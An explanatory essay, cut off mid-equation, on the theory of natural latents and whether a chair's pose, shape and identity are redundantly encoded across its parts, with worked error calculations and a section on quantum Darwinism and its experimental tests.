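# Persons and physical objects as redundantly encoded latents

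## What does it mean to say that a concept is redundantly encoded?

The theory of natural latents is a mathematical account of when two minds that model the same world must share a concept. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, developed it, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states its main theorems. Its central requirement is redundancy, which means that several separate parts of the world must each hold enough information to recover the concept. Their examples are mostly gases, dice and coins. Everyday talk is often about particular things, such as this chair or this person, and it is less obvious that these meet the theory's conditions than that the temperature of a gas does.

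Suppose Alice and Bob look at the same chair, Alice from the front and Bob from behind. Alice sees the seat and the front legs, and Bob sees the rear of the backrest. They may see none of the same surface, yet when Alice says that the chair is in the way, Bob moves the right object. It is not clear what guarantees this. Wentworth and Lorell trace the difficulty to a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two models can make exactly the same checkable predictions and have completely different internal structures. Bob could predict everything about the chair that Alice predicts without his model containing anything that matches her idea of it. In practice, people do seem to agree on what they are talking about, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find conditions under which this agreement must occur.

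### Observables, latents and bits

An observable is a part of the world, or a measurement of it, that a model treats as a random variable, meaning a quantity with a probability for each of its possible values. The look of the chair's front is one observable, X₁, and the look of its back is another, X₂. A latent is a variable in a model that the observer never sees directly and has to infer from observables.

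On this usage the chair itself is a latent, even though it is in plain view. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explainer on Wentworth and Lorell's work, gives the example of a ball. A person has visual data and perhaps some tactile data. The brain assembles "this specific ball" from them and drops nearly everything about the ball's atoms. The particular ball is therefore inferred, just as the general idea of a ball is.

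Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Λ whose values have probabilities p, the entropy H(Λ) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs in order to specify Λ. If it is zero, X determines Λ. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂) is the number of bits by which knowing one observable reduces uncertainty about the other.

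### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between observables when they are independent of one another once the latent is known. For two observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The standard example of mediation is a die of unknown bias, where the bias is the latent and the rolls are the observables. A run of sixes makes another six more likely when the bias is unknown, but earlier rolls don't help predict the next one once the bias is known exactly. For two observables, the mediation error is their mutual information given the latent, which is zero when mediation is perfect.

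Mediation alone is easy to achieve. The entire look of the chair's front, X₁, trivially mediates between front and back, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing further from it. A mediator can therefore include any amount of irrelevant detail.

The second condition removes the excess. A latent is redundant over the observables when each of them is enough to recover it, and Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a redund. Allowing for an error of ε bits, the condition is:

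H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

In one example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches. The bicycle's colour is a redund over the patches insofar as any one patch reveals it. Redundancy is also easy to satisfy with a variable that carries less information. "Reddish or not" is a redund too, and so is a constant.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately, over a stated set of observables. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical essay, gives an example in which both hold exactly. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines. Both finished pictures contain all the green lines, so either picture is enough to recover them. Given the green lines, the rest of Alice's picture gives no information about the rest of Bob's. The green lines are therefore exactly the information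 the two pictures share.

### Why any mediator determines any redund

The central theorem is that if M mediates between the observables and R is a redund over the same observables, then M determines R. M and R can come from different people's models, and neither person has to know how the other's model works.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares M to a pipe, because information can pass between X₁ and X₂ only through M. R is present in full in both X₁ and X₂, so it must have gone through the pipe, and anyone who knows what was in the pipe can work out R.

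The same reasoning gives a bound on the error. Let μ be the mediation error of M and ρ the redundancy error of R, so that at most ρ bits of R remain uncertain given either observable. Consider an observer who knows M and wants to infer R.

1. If the observer also learns X₁, at most ρ bits of R remain. What matters is therefore how much X₁ can add about R beyond M.
2. X₁ cannot add more about R than it adds about X₂ and R together. Given M, it adds at most μ bits about X₂, because M mediates.
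3. For someone who knows X₂, only ρ bits of R were uncertain in the first place, so X₁ can add at most ρ more.

Summing the terms gives the bound H(R | M) ≤ μ + 2ρ, where μ is the mediation error and ρ is the redundancy error. Small violations of the conditions therefore lead to small violations of the conclusion. This matters because hardly anything outside a toy example satisfies the conditions exactly.

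Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables. Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, so Λ determines Λ′. Λ′ is also a mediator and Λ is also a redund, so Λ′ determines Λ. The natural latent is therefore unique up to relabelling, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit are relabellings of the same temperature. In the approximate case, each latent has only a few bits of uncertainty given the other, with the same bound.

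The result makes three assumptions about Alice and Bob. They divide the scene into the same observables. They assign the same joint probabilities to what the front and back look like, although each has seen only one side. Bob's latent accounts for everything that links the front and back. Under these assumptions, if Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's. His may contain much more than hers, unless it is natural too.

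Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob is free to use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his mediator, so if Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, her latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee covers only information, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which word goes with which latent.

They want this guarantee because people and AI systems may model the same world with different internal concepts, and translating between them is safe only for concepts that both must have. If a person's concept is a natural latent and the assumptions hold, the AI's latents contain enough information to reconstruct it.

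An older, looser version of the theory requires only that each part give the same information about the latent, so the latent can keep some randomness of its own. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they could always replace such a "stochastic" latent with a deterministic one that was almost as good. An update to the forum version of their paper withdraws that claim because the proof had a fatal flaw. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) gives a new proof for two observables, verified in the proof-checking program Lean, that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. Contributors to the discussion soon reduced that factor to 96. This is still too loose for most uses, because a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee a deterministic one only to within about 1 bit, which is all the information in a fair coin flip. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that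 the true factor is near 2.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell calculate a numerical result for one example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is the mediator M, and the median of the first batch is the redund R.

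Given the bias, the flips are independent, so μ is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. In that range, the uncertainty about the median is up to one bit, which gives a rough estimate of at most 0.06 bits overall. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

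By the theorem, then, the uncertainty about Carol's median given the bias is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. Under a normal approximation, the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median satisfies redundancy but not mediation, so it is not a natural latent here. By the same sort of approximation, the two batches share nearly 4 bits, and the median accounts for just under one of them. The bias does better on mediation, but its exact value has infinitely many digits and no batch could recover them all, so redundancy holds only for a rounded bias. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained. When people call the bias an approximate natural latent, they mean the bias rounded so that both errors are tolerable.

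### Parts that are too small

With too few flips, no natural latent exists. *The Concepts*, the less technical essay, uses three single flips of one coin as the three observables. The bias still mediates between them, but one flip gives very little information about the bias. A redund must be recoverable from the first flip, which has only two values, so the only candidates are the flip itself (or a relabelling of it) and a constant. The first flip fails because it cannot be recovered from the others. Under Carol's even prior, the second flip matches the first two times in three, which leaves 0.92 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the first. The constant fails because it does not mediate between the flips, so heads on one still makes heads on the next more likely.

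In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent exists if and only if each observable on its own gives the same value for some quantity, and the observables are independent given that quantity.

Allowing approximation makes it harder to tell whether a concept is redundantly encoded. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any two observables have two trivial candidate latents. One is a copy of either observable, which mediates perfectly and is redundant to the extent that the other observable predicts it. The other is a constant, which is perfectly redundant and whose only error is the mutual information it fails to explain. For two single flips of Carol's coin, the constant's error is only 0.08 bits. A small error is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found a concept, since the latent also has to contain some information.

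When parts are too small to recover the latent individually, the usual remedy is to group them. Strong redundancy, the condition given above, requires that any single part be enough to recover the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that the latent be recoverable after any one part is removed. A thousand rolls of a die are weakly redundant for the die's bias, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. They fall far short of strong redundancy. The weak condition gives a poor error bound, which grows with the number of parts.

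So Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the remaining 500 as another. Either chunk gives a decent estimate of the bias, which restores strong redundancy over two observables and makes the bound much tighter. The essay groups dogs in the same way. One dog may have three legs, so no single dog shows what dogs are generally like, but a random thousand dogs do, and so do another random thousand.

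Chunking does not always work. Take three cards: two record independent fair coin tosses, and the third records whether the tosses matched. Any two cards reveal all three, so the full record satisfies weak redundancy. But every split into two chunks leaves at least one card by itself, and a single card holds only half of the 2 bits. The trick needs enough parts for each chunk to be informative alone. It also needs chunks without strong local links between them, and for that reason the standard gas example uses regions some distance apart. (A splinter of a chair raises the same worry about size as a single coin flip.)

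### Where it is, what it is like, and which one it is

"The chair" in Alice's sentence can be the answer to three different questions, so the claim that the chair is redundantly encoded is ambiguous unless we specify which question we mean.

The chair's pose, its position and orientation at one time, specifies *where it is*. For a rigid object, *what it is like* is mainly its geometry, the fixed arrangement of its parts relative to one another. It also includes colour and material. An identity variable specifies *which one it is* by picking out one member of a stated set of candidates.

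A chair's pose, geometry and identity are distinct. Pushing the chair across the room changes its pose but not its geometry. Two chairs with the same geometry are still two chairs. Philosophers use the term "numerical identity" for being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Similarly, a full description of a face may settle what someone looks like without settling which of two identical twins she is.

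The essay finds two natural latents in a rigid chair: its pose, which answers "where", and its geometry, which answers "what". Neither is an identity variable, and the theorem doesn't justify inferring identity from them. Alice and Bob might agree perfectly on a chair's pose and shape while Alice thinks it is her grandmother's chair and Bob thinks it is a replica.

The identity variable also depends on the list of candidates, which a chair alone does not determine. With N equally likely candidates, its entropy is log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two chairs, 3 bits for eight, and almost 10 bits for a thousand. The entropy also depends on the probabilities. If Bob is already 90% sure which of eight chairs is in front of him, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven, the entropy is only about 0.75 bits.

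Whether an observable reveals identity therefore depends on the list of candidates. In a room with one blue chair, a glimpse of blue paint is enough to identify the chair. In a warehouse with 200 blue chairs, the same glimpse leaves log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of uncertainty. An identity variable can be a perfect redund over the front and back of a chair for one list and a very poor one for another. Two observers with different lists will also usually expect to see different things, which violates the theorem's assumption that they make the same predictions.

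With only one candidate, the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0. The question "Which one is it?" then has a fixed answer, so every part of the chair trivially determines it. The identity variable is now the constant latent from Harwood's argument, which has no redundancy error but also carries no information.

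## Does each part of a rigid object reveal where the whole object is?

Of the three questions about a chair, "Where is it?" fits the theory best. Wentworth and Lorell use a wooden chair as their example of a rigid body, because its many small parts all move approximately together. Someone who knows the chair's geometry and the position and orientation of any one part at a given moment knows roughly where every other part is at that moment, which gives redundancy. For mediation, they treat the small vibrations of the parts as roughly independent given the chair's overall pose. Under these two assumptions, the pose is a natural latent over the positions and orientations of the parts at a single time.

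*Anatomy of a Gear* describes how a few overall quantities, including position and orientation, summarise the positions and motions of all the atoms in a rigid object. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* adds that this summary can be recovered from many parts of the object. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to estimate the gear's rotation speed precisely, and that speed predicts how the other patches move.

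The recovery step is simple to write down. Let T be the pose of the chair and Tᵢ the pose of part i. The geometry supplies a fixed offset gᵢ, a shift and a turn that lead from the chair's reference point to the part:

Tᵢ = T gᵢ, and therefore T = Tᵢ gᵢ⁻¹

Suppose the top of the backrest is 45 cm above the centre of the seat and 20 cm behind it. An observer who finds the top of the backrest can locate the centre of the seat by going 45 cm down and 20 cm forward, using the backrest's orientation to determine which way is down and which is forward. The observer could start from a different part and use its offset to find the same point.

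A part reveals where the whole object is only to someone who knows the offsets between the parts. If a chair leg sticks out from under a dust sheet, a passer-by can see where the leg is without knowing whether the backrest rises 40 cm or 80 cm above the seat. So the pose is a natural latent *given* the geometry, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a separate latent over time.

### How much of a chair fixes its pose

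A pose in three dimensions consists of six numbers, three for the position of a reference point and three for orientation. Suppose an observer can measure points on the chair exactly and knows which point is which.

1. The first point supplies three numbers. The chair can still swing around that point in any direction.
2. The second point is at a known distance from the first, so it must lie somewhere on a sphere, and its location supplies only two more numbers. The chair can still spin about the line through both points.
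3. A third point off that line can now move only around a circle, so its location supplies the last number. A third point on the line would have supplied nothing.

Three points that don't lie on one line are therefore enough to locate a rigid object, but one point is not. LaValle (2020), writing about motion tracking for virtual reality, notes that one point is enough to track a body that can slide but not turn, because all its points shift by the same amount. A single photograph provides less information than a measurement in three dimensions, because each point supplies two numbers instead of three. Three points then supply six numbers, but as many as four different poses can fit them.

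A part therefore has to be large enough to show its own orientation. Wentworth and Lorell assume this, since each of their observables is the position *and orientation* of a part. Someone looking at a real chair can't assume it, and even a large part may not show its orientation. A plain patch in the middle of a large flat tabletop shows three numbers, the table's height and its tilt in two directions. If someone slides the table a little, or turns it without tilting it, the patch looks the same.

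A plain round chair leg reveals more, giving five numbers, but it looks the same however far it has turned about its own axis. Someone who sees only the leg can't tell which direction the rest of the chair is in. Counting to the nearest degree, there are 360 possible directions, which leaves log₂ 360, or about 8.5, bits of uncertainty.

### An object on a ten-metre track

Wentworth and Lorell give no figures for how well one part of the chair reveals its pose when the measurements are noisy, but a simpler case is easy to calculate. An object slides along a straight track 10 m long and cannot turn, so a single number gives its pose. All positions are equally likely beforehand. A sensor on each part measures the object's position with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1 mm, so about two readings in three fall within 1 mm of the true position. The noise is independent between sensors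 and represents the small vibrations of the chair. Two of the readings are X₁ and X₂.

As with the bias of Carol's coin, only a rounded value can be the latent, so we use the position to the nearest centimetre. There are 1,000 possible bins, so specifying one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Redundancy depends on how close a reading falls to the edge of a bin. A reading in the middle leaves almost no doubt, and a reading exactly on the boundary between two bins leaves 1 bit. At 1 mm from the boundary, there is a 16% chance that the object is really in the next bin, which amounts to 0.63 bits of doubt. At 2 mm the chance is about 2% and the doubt 0.16 bits. Averaging over all possible readings gives a simple rule for bins several times wider than the noise, where σ is the noise and w is the bin width:

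redundancy error ≈ 2.6 × σ / w

With 1 mm of noise and 1 cm bins, the error is about 0.26 bits, and the best guess from a single reading is the wrong bin about 8% of the time.

By the theorem, if Bob has any latent that fully accounts for what the readings have in common, Alice's centimetre is uncertain by at most 2 × 0.26, or 0.52 bits, given that latent. His model therefore contains at least 9.4 of her 10 bits, however he represents position.

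The centimetre itself is a poor mediator, though. Suppose Alice knows that the object is between 4.37 m and 4.38 m. If the first sensor reads 4.372 m, the second will probably read something close to that. So the readings still share information about where in the bin the object lies. The amount is:

mediation error ≈ log₂(w / σ) − 2.55 + 3.4 × σ / w

The first two terms compare the width of the bin with the typical gap between two readings, and the last corrects for the edges. For 1 cm bins the error is about 1.1 bits, which is small compared with the 10.7 bits that the two readings share when the bin is unknown, but four times the redundancy error.

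The missing 1.1 bits matter if Bob also uses centimetre bins. Suppose the boundaries of his bins fall halfway between hers. Each of his bins then overlaps two of hers, and the object is equally likely to be in either, so he needs exactly 1 more bit to know her bin. This doesn't contradict the bound of 0.52 bits, which assumed that Bob's mediator was perfect. With a mediation error of 1.1 bits, the bound rises to 1.1 + 0.52, or about 1.6 bits.

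### The choice of bin width

Alice could reduce the redundancy error by using wider bins, so that fewer readings fall near an edge. With 10 cm bins, the redundancy error falls to 0.03 bits, but the mediation error rises to 4.1 bits. With 1 mm bins, the mediation error falls and the redundancy error rises.

| Bin width | Information in the latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
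| 1 mm | 13.3 bits | 2.1 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 1 cm | 10.0 bits | 0.26 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 10 cm | 6.6 bits | 0.03 bits | 4.1 bits |

No width makes both errors negligible. The quantity in the theorem, the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, is lowest at a width of about 6 mm, where it is still about 1.5 bits.

Better sensors don't lower that minimum, because both formulas depend only on the ratio of bin width to noise. If the noise falls to 0.01 mm and the bins shrink to 0.1 mm, the errors are still 0.26 and 1.1 bits, but there are now 100,000 bins, so the latent carries 16.6 bits instead of 10. A longer track also adds information without changing the errors. So position is a good natural latent in the sense that the errors are a small and shrinking share of the information, though they don't approach zero.

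The same holds with more dimensions. Two numbers give the position of a chair on a floor 10 m square, and a third gives the direction it faces. Specifying all three to the nearest centimetre and degree takes about 28 bits. If each part reveals all three numbers with independent noise one-tenth as large as these bins, seeing one part leaves roughly 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the chair's position and direction.

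This also answers Harwood's point about trivial latents. On the track, a constant latent has a mediation error of 10.7 bits, so a latent that reduces the total error to 1.5 bits carries information about the object.

### What all the parts reveal together

Some error remains even without rounding. The older, looser version of the theory lets the latent be the exact position, which mediates perfectly. Its redundancy error is the amount of information about the position that the other readings would add to the first. With two sensors on the track, that is half a bit, because averaging two readings cuts the noise by a factor of √2, and log₂ √2 is 0.5.

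*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* reports a test very close to this case. The latent is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution and measured 24 times, with independent noise half as large as the number's spread. The mediation error was zero to within numerical precision. The weak redundancy error, which compares all the measurements with all but one, was 0.03 bits, while the strong redundancy error, which compares all the measurements with just one, was 2.14 bits.

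The difference is easy to check by hand. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent sources add up. The prior contributes 1 unit and each reading contributes 4, so one reading brings the total to 5 and all 24 bring it to 97. With one reading, the shortfall is ½ log₂(97/5), or 2.14 bits. With all but one, the precision is 93 and the shortfall is ½ log₂(97/93), or 0.03 bits. Chunking helps here as it did with the die, since either half of the readings gives a precision of 49 and a shortfall of just under half a bit.

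To check whether a different latent would do better, the essay constructs one without guessing what it should be. The method replaces each reading with a random draw from its distribution given all the other readings, and uses the full set of replacements as the latent. This preserves any information that the readings share and removes noise peculiar to one reading. The essay also proves a limit on how much worse this latent can be than the best one when there are three or more observables. In the test, the constructed latent's strong redundancy error was 2.13 bits, almost the same as before.

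The chair's parts together therefore fix its position more precisely than any one part does. If 10,000 sensors each had independent noise of 1 mm, their average would be accurate to 0.01 mm. The chair has a position to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, and someone with access to every sensor could state it. But no single part reveals the position that precisely, so the guarantee does not cover it for an Alice and a Bob who each see one part.

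### Small parts and long distances

On the track, every part was equally useful for locating the whole object, but this is not true when the object can turn. An error in one part's orientation then causes a position error that grows with distance from that part. An error of 1 degree puts a point 1 m away about 17 mm out of place.

Short parts give especially poor estimates of a rigid object's orientation. If Alice can locate each end of a 5 cm strip at one end of a rigid frame to within 1 mm, her estimate of the strip's direction is off by about 1.6 degrees. When she extends the line to a point 1 m away, her sideways error is about 28 mm, which leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty about the point's sideways position to the nearest centimetre. With a 50 cm strip and the same precision at each end, the error at that distance is about 2 mm and the uncertainty is about 0.6 bits.

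Similarly, the claim that any patch of the gear reveals its rotation speed holds only for patches that are not too close to the centre. An observer gets the rotation speed by dividing a patch's speed by its distance from the axle. If the measured speed may be wrong by 1 cm per second, a patch 5 cm from the axle gives the rotation speed to within 0.2 radians per second, but a patch 5 mm from the axle gives it only to within 2 radians per second.

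How well a part reveals the position of the chair therefore depends on which point we choose to stand for the chair. Seeing only a foot of the chair gives an excellent estimate of where that foot is, but a worse one of where the top of the backrest is. The reverse is true for someone who sees only the backrest. If we choose a point in the middle, such as the centre of the seat, the error varies less from part to part.

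### Objects that look the same after a turn

A plain, uniform sphere looks the same in every orientation, so you can't tell its orientation by looking at it. Since orientation doesn't affect the appearance of any part, mediation doesn't require the latent to include it, and leaving it out isn't a failure of redundancy. The natural latent over the sphere's appearance is just the position of its centre, which takes three numbers to specify. Anyone who knows the radius can work out that position from a small patch of the surface, since the centre lies one radius inward from the patch.

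The result depends on what we count as an observable. If the observables are the positions of particular grains of the material, and the observer can tell the grains apart, three grains are enough to determine the sphere's orientation, just as they are for a chair. The sphere's symmetry hides its orientation only if the observer can't tell one patch from another.

Suppose we paint a single red dot on the sphere. Alice, who can see the dot, knows a lot about the sphere's orientation. Bob, on the other side, knows only that the dot is not on his side. The surface as a whole contains the information, but not every part of it does, so the orientation is still not redundant. A map of the world painted over the whole surface would make it redundant, at least for observers who know some geography and can see more than open ocean.

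Partial symmetry hides part of an object's orientation. A square stool with four identical legs looks the same after every quarter turn. Stating its direction to the nearest degree takes 8.5 bits, but 2 of them can't be determined by looking at the stool. The remaining 6.5 can be part of a natural latent.

An ordinary chair's backrest distinguishes its legs, but someone who sees only one leg may not be able to tell which of the four it is, and would then have four candidate positions for the seat. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theory because its observables are labelled. For example, X₁ is always the front left leg, and only its pose is uncertain. People looking at a chair have to work out for themselves which leg they are seeing.

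### Heat, sound and other background conditions

Mediation rests on the assumption that the parts vibrate independently once we know the pose. Wentworth and Lorell say they typically picture a chair this way, but might need a more accurate model for its acoustics or heat flow.

Sound breaks the assumption because it makes the parts of the frame vibrate in a coordinated way. If someone raps on the chair, its two sides may move apart and back together many times a second. The pose stays the same, but the displacement of one side at a given instant predicts the displacement of the other. Choosing parts that are far apart helps less here than in the gas example, because the chair's slowest vibrations involve the whole frame.

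How much this matters depends on how precise the measurements are. Suppose the two sides move in opposite directions by about 0.01 mm. If the sensors have independent noise of 1 mm, the shared motion is lost in the noise and causes a mediation error of less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. If the sensors are accurate to 0.001 mm, the error is about 2.8 bits. Someone looking for a chair to sit on can ignore its acoustics, but a violin designer has to consider how the wood vibrates.

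Temperature is a similar case. If the observables include each part's temperature, one warm part makes it likely that the others are warm too, wherever the chair is standing. When the whole chair is at one temperature, every part reveals it, so we can restore mediation by adding the temperature to the latent alongside the pose. When one leg is next to a radiator, no single part reveals the whole pattern of heat, so adding the pattern to the latent would break redundancy. We can instead treat the pattern as background information that the observer already has.

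Wentworth and Lorell take this second route. They say that position and orientation are a natural latent over the rigid body "given acoustics and temperature". If B stands for the background information, the two conditions become:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ, B) = P(X₁ | Λ, B) × P(X₂ | Λ, B)

H(Λ | Xᵢ, B) ≤ ε for every i

They also discuss a gas that cools until it solidifies. Before the change, temperature and pressure are natural latents over its regions. Afterwards, the small pieces hold a fixed arrangement, and each reveals the position and orientation of the whole. They add that temperature and pressure are "presumably" no longer natural latents. This seems too strong for temperature, because a solid that has settled to an even temperature has the same temperature in every piece. More accurately, position and orientation join temperature as natural latents. Their own treatment of the chair fits this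 reading, because it has to set temperature aside explicitly.

Conditioning on background information has a price. The proof of the theorem still works if we add B to every step, but the conclusion changes in the same way:

H(R | M, B) ≤ μ + 2ρ

Bob's latent now determines Alice's only for someone who also has the background information B. The heat of a chair rarely matters here, since hardly anyone needs it to say where the chair is. Geometry matters most. If Bob has seen one leg but doesn't know the chair's shape, he may know that leg's exact pose and still be unable to work out where Alice thinks the seat is.

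Too much background information causes the opposite problem. If B includes a floor plan that gives the exact position and orientation of every chair in the room, the pose has zero entropy conditional on B. Every part then counts as revealing the pose perfectly, but only because B already determines it.

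## Why do separate observers agree on where an object is?

Alice and Bob see the chair by the light that scatters off it. Some of that light enters Alice's eyes and some enters Bob's, but no photon reaches both. We can therefore take the two batches of light as the observables, instead of the chair's parts. For Alice and Bob to agree on where the chair is, each must be able to recover the chair's position from their own batch.

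Quantum physics makes this agreement harder to explain, because measuring a quantum object generally changes its state. If several people each measured a different property of one particle, their results could be incompatible, and the last measurement would leave the particle in a state that had little relation to the earlier results. The physicist Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators developed a theory called quantum Darwinism to explain why this doesn't happen with everyday objects such as chairs.

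### How light copies a position

Riedel and Zurek (2011), in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, use a chair as their everyday example, but they do their calculations for a tiny sphere. The process has four steps:

1. The sphere starts in a superposition of two positions, meaning a quantum state in which it is not definitely at either one.
2. A photon scatters off the sphere. The photon's state afterwards depends slightly on where the sphere is.
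3. As more photons scatter, any interference between the two positions becomes undetectable in the sphere itself. Physicists call this decoherence. The states that survive it are called pointer states, and here they are the two definite positions.
4. One photon carries only a faint trace of the position, but a large group carries a clear record. Alice catches one group and Bob catches another, and both infer the same position.

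Neither of them disturbs the sphere, because the photons have already left it. A chair is likewise unaffected by whether Alice opens her eyes.

Observers also can't get incompatible answers by choosing to look for different properties. No physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so only the pointer states leave copies in many places. A small share of the light contains information about the sphere's position and almost nothing about the original superposition.

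Earlier work on decoherence covered the third step and treated the information in the surroundings as lost. Zurek (2009) points out in *Quantum Darwinism* that observers get most of their data from those surroundings.

### Counting the copies

To measure how widely the light spreads the position, Zurek and his colleagues take a fragment of the environment, such as 2% of the photons, and calculate its mutual information with the object. They then find the smallest fragment that supplies all but a small share δ of the information about the object's pointer state. If that fragment is a fraction f of the environment, the redundancy is:

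R = 1 / f

If 2% of the photons supply 90% of the information, R is 50 for δ = 0.1, so 50 observers with separate fragments could each work out the position fairly reliably. Zurek's redundancy is therefore a number of copies, while Wentworth and Lorell's is a condition on a latent. The two are closely connected in classical information theory. If the position is one of two equally likely places, a deficit of 10% means a fragment leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about it, which is the redundancy error.

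*Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (Riedel and Zurek, 2010) derives a formula for how the information depends on the fragment's size when the light comes from one direction. The table applies it to a sphere with two equally likely positions, after 100 times the decoherence time (the time scale on which the superposition decays). The last column is the error rate of the best measurement that quantum theory allows.

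| Share of photons | Mutual information with the sphere | Chance of inferring the wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.72 bits | 10% |
| 2% | 0.90 bits | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.995 bits | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | practically 0 |
| 100% | 2.00 bits | practically 0 |

As the fragment grows to include more photons, its information about the sphere rises steeply and then stays near 1 bit over almost the whole range. Physicists look for this plateau as a sign of quantum Darwinism. On the plateau, extra photons only confirm what the observer already knows. The second bit appears only when the fragment includes nearly every photon, which is more light than any ordinary observer can collect. It concerns the quantum link between the sphere and the light as a whole.

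Redundancy grows in proportion to time, because photons keep arriving. It depends only weakly on how much information a copy may lack, so requiring each copy to hold 99% of the information instead of 90% cuts the number of copies by slightly more than half.

The result is similar for more than two positions. Riedel and Zurek (2011) considered M equally likely positions that are all equally easy to tell apart, and found a plateau at log₂ M bits. In practice, nearby positions are harder to distinguish. When two positions are much closer together than the wavelength of the light, copies form at a rate proportional to the square of the distance between them, so positions a tenth as far apart leave a hundredth as many copies in the same time. As on the ten-metre track, observers can easily agree on a coarse position but need more data to agree on a fine one.

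### A grain of dust in sunlight

Riedel and Zurek's 2010 paper states that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a 1-µm-wide dust grain about 100 million times in the scattered photons. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) repeats the figure for an information deficit of 10% and a superposition 1 µm wide.

The figure of 100 million copies seems far too high for a real grain of that size. Full sunlight delivers roughly 4 × 10²¹ photons per square metre per second, so only about 3,000 strike the grain in a microsecond. A grain can scatter a few times more light than falls on its cross-section, but each separate copy needs at least one scattered photon, so 100 million copies would need tens of thousands of times more photons than arrive.

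The likely cause is that the formula assumes a grain much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which is about half a micrometre for visible light. The rate of copying grows with the sixth power of the radius for very small grains, but applying that rule to a 1 µm grain greatly overstates how much light it scatters.

The error doesn't affect the explanation of everyday agreement. Even if every photon that struck the grain carried a full record, 100 million copies would take about 30 milliseconds to form, which is less than the blink of an eye. A chair has a far larger surface and scatters many more photons.

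### Tests with superconducting circuits

Experimenters can't practically collect all the light that scatters off a grain of dust, so they have tested quantum Darwinism on small quantum systems that they can measure completely. Two tests with photons were published in 2018 and 2019, and one with defects in diamond in 2019. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests showed only limited signs of quantum Darwinism, partly because the environments were small.

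Their own first experiment used 12 superconducting qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. Two linked qubits represented the object, with 00 and 11 as its pointer states, and the other ten represented the photons in its environment. The team used operations of random strength to record the object's state imperfectly in each of the ten. They then measured all the qubits and reconstructed the object's state for each outcome. With more environment qubits, these states clustered more tightly around 00 and 11. The balance of 0s and 1s in a fragment of the environment indicated whether the object was in 00 or 11, and larger fragments indicated this more clearly.

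The mutual information for this circuit came from numerical simulation. The team measured it directly in a second circuit with nine qubits: one for the object, four for its environment, and four to perturb that environment. At the setting that made the best copies, a single environment qubit supplied almost the full 1 bit. Adding a second and a third made little difference, but including all four raised the total to about 1.83 bits, close to the theoretical 2. As in the table, the information plateaus and then rises at the end.

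Zhu and colleagues call their result a complete verification of the theory's predictions. It is strong evidence that the plateau appears when an object's interactions with its surroundings copy its state. But the experimenters designed the interactions to copy the state, so we can't infer from the circuits how often natural environments do the same. The robustness test was also mild, since the four perturbing qubits have no effect at the best setting and only a small one near it.

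### From separate records to a natural latent

A plateau in the mutual information doesn't guarantee that observers can extract all of that information. In the table, 2% of the photons share 0.90 bits with the sphere, but the best measurement of those photons yields only about 0.78 bits. Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki (2013), in *Quantum Origins Of Objectivity*, give an example in which a fragment has exactly the mutual information that the plateau requires but is still entangled with the object, so the two share a quantum correlation with no classical counterpart.

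They start instead from a definition of objectivity: many observers can find out the object's state independently and without perturbing it. They take "without perturbing" in a strict sense, so that the measurements must leave the joint state of the object and the fragments unchanged once the results are forgotten. They also assume that decoherence is complete and that the fragments have nothing in common except information about the object. From these assumptions they derive a particular form for the joint state, which they call spectrum broadcast structure:

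ρ = Σᵢ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ¹ ⊗ ρᵢ² ⊗ …

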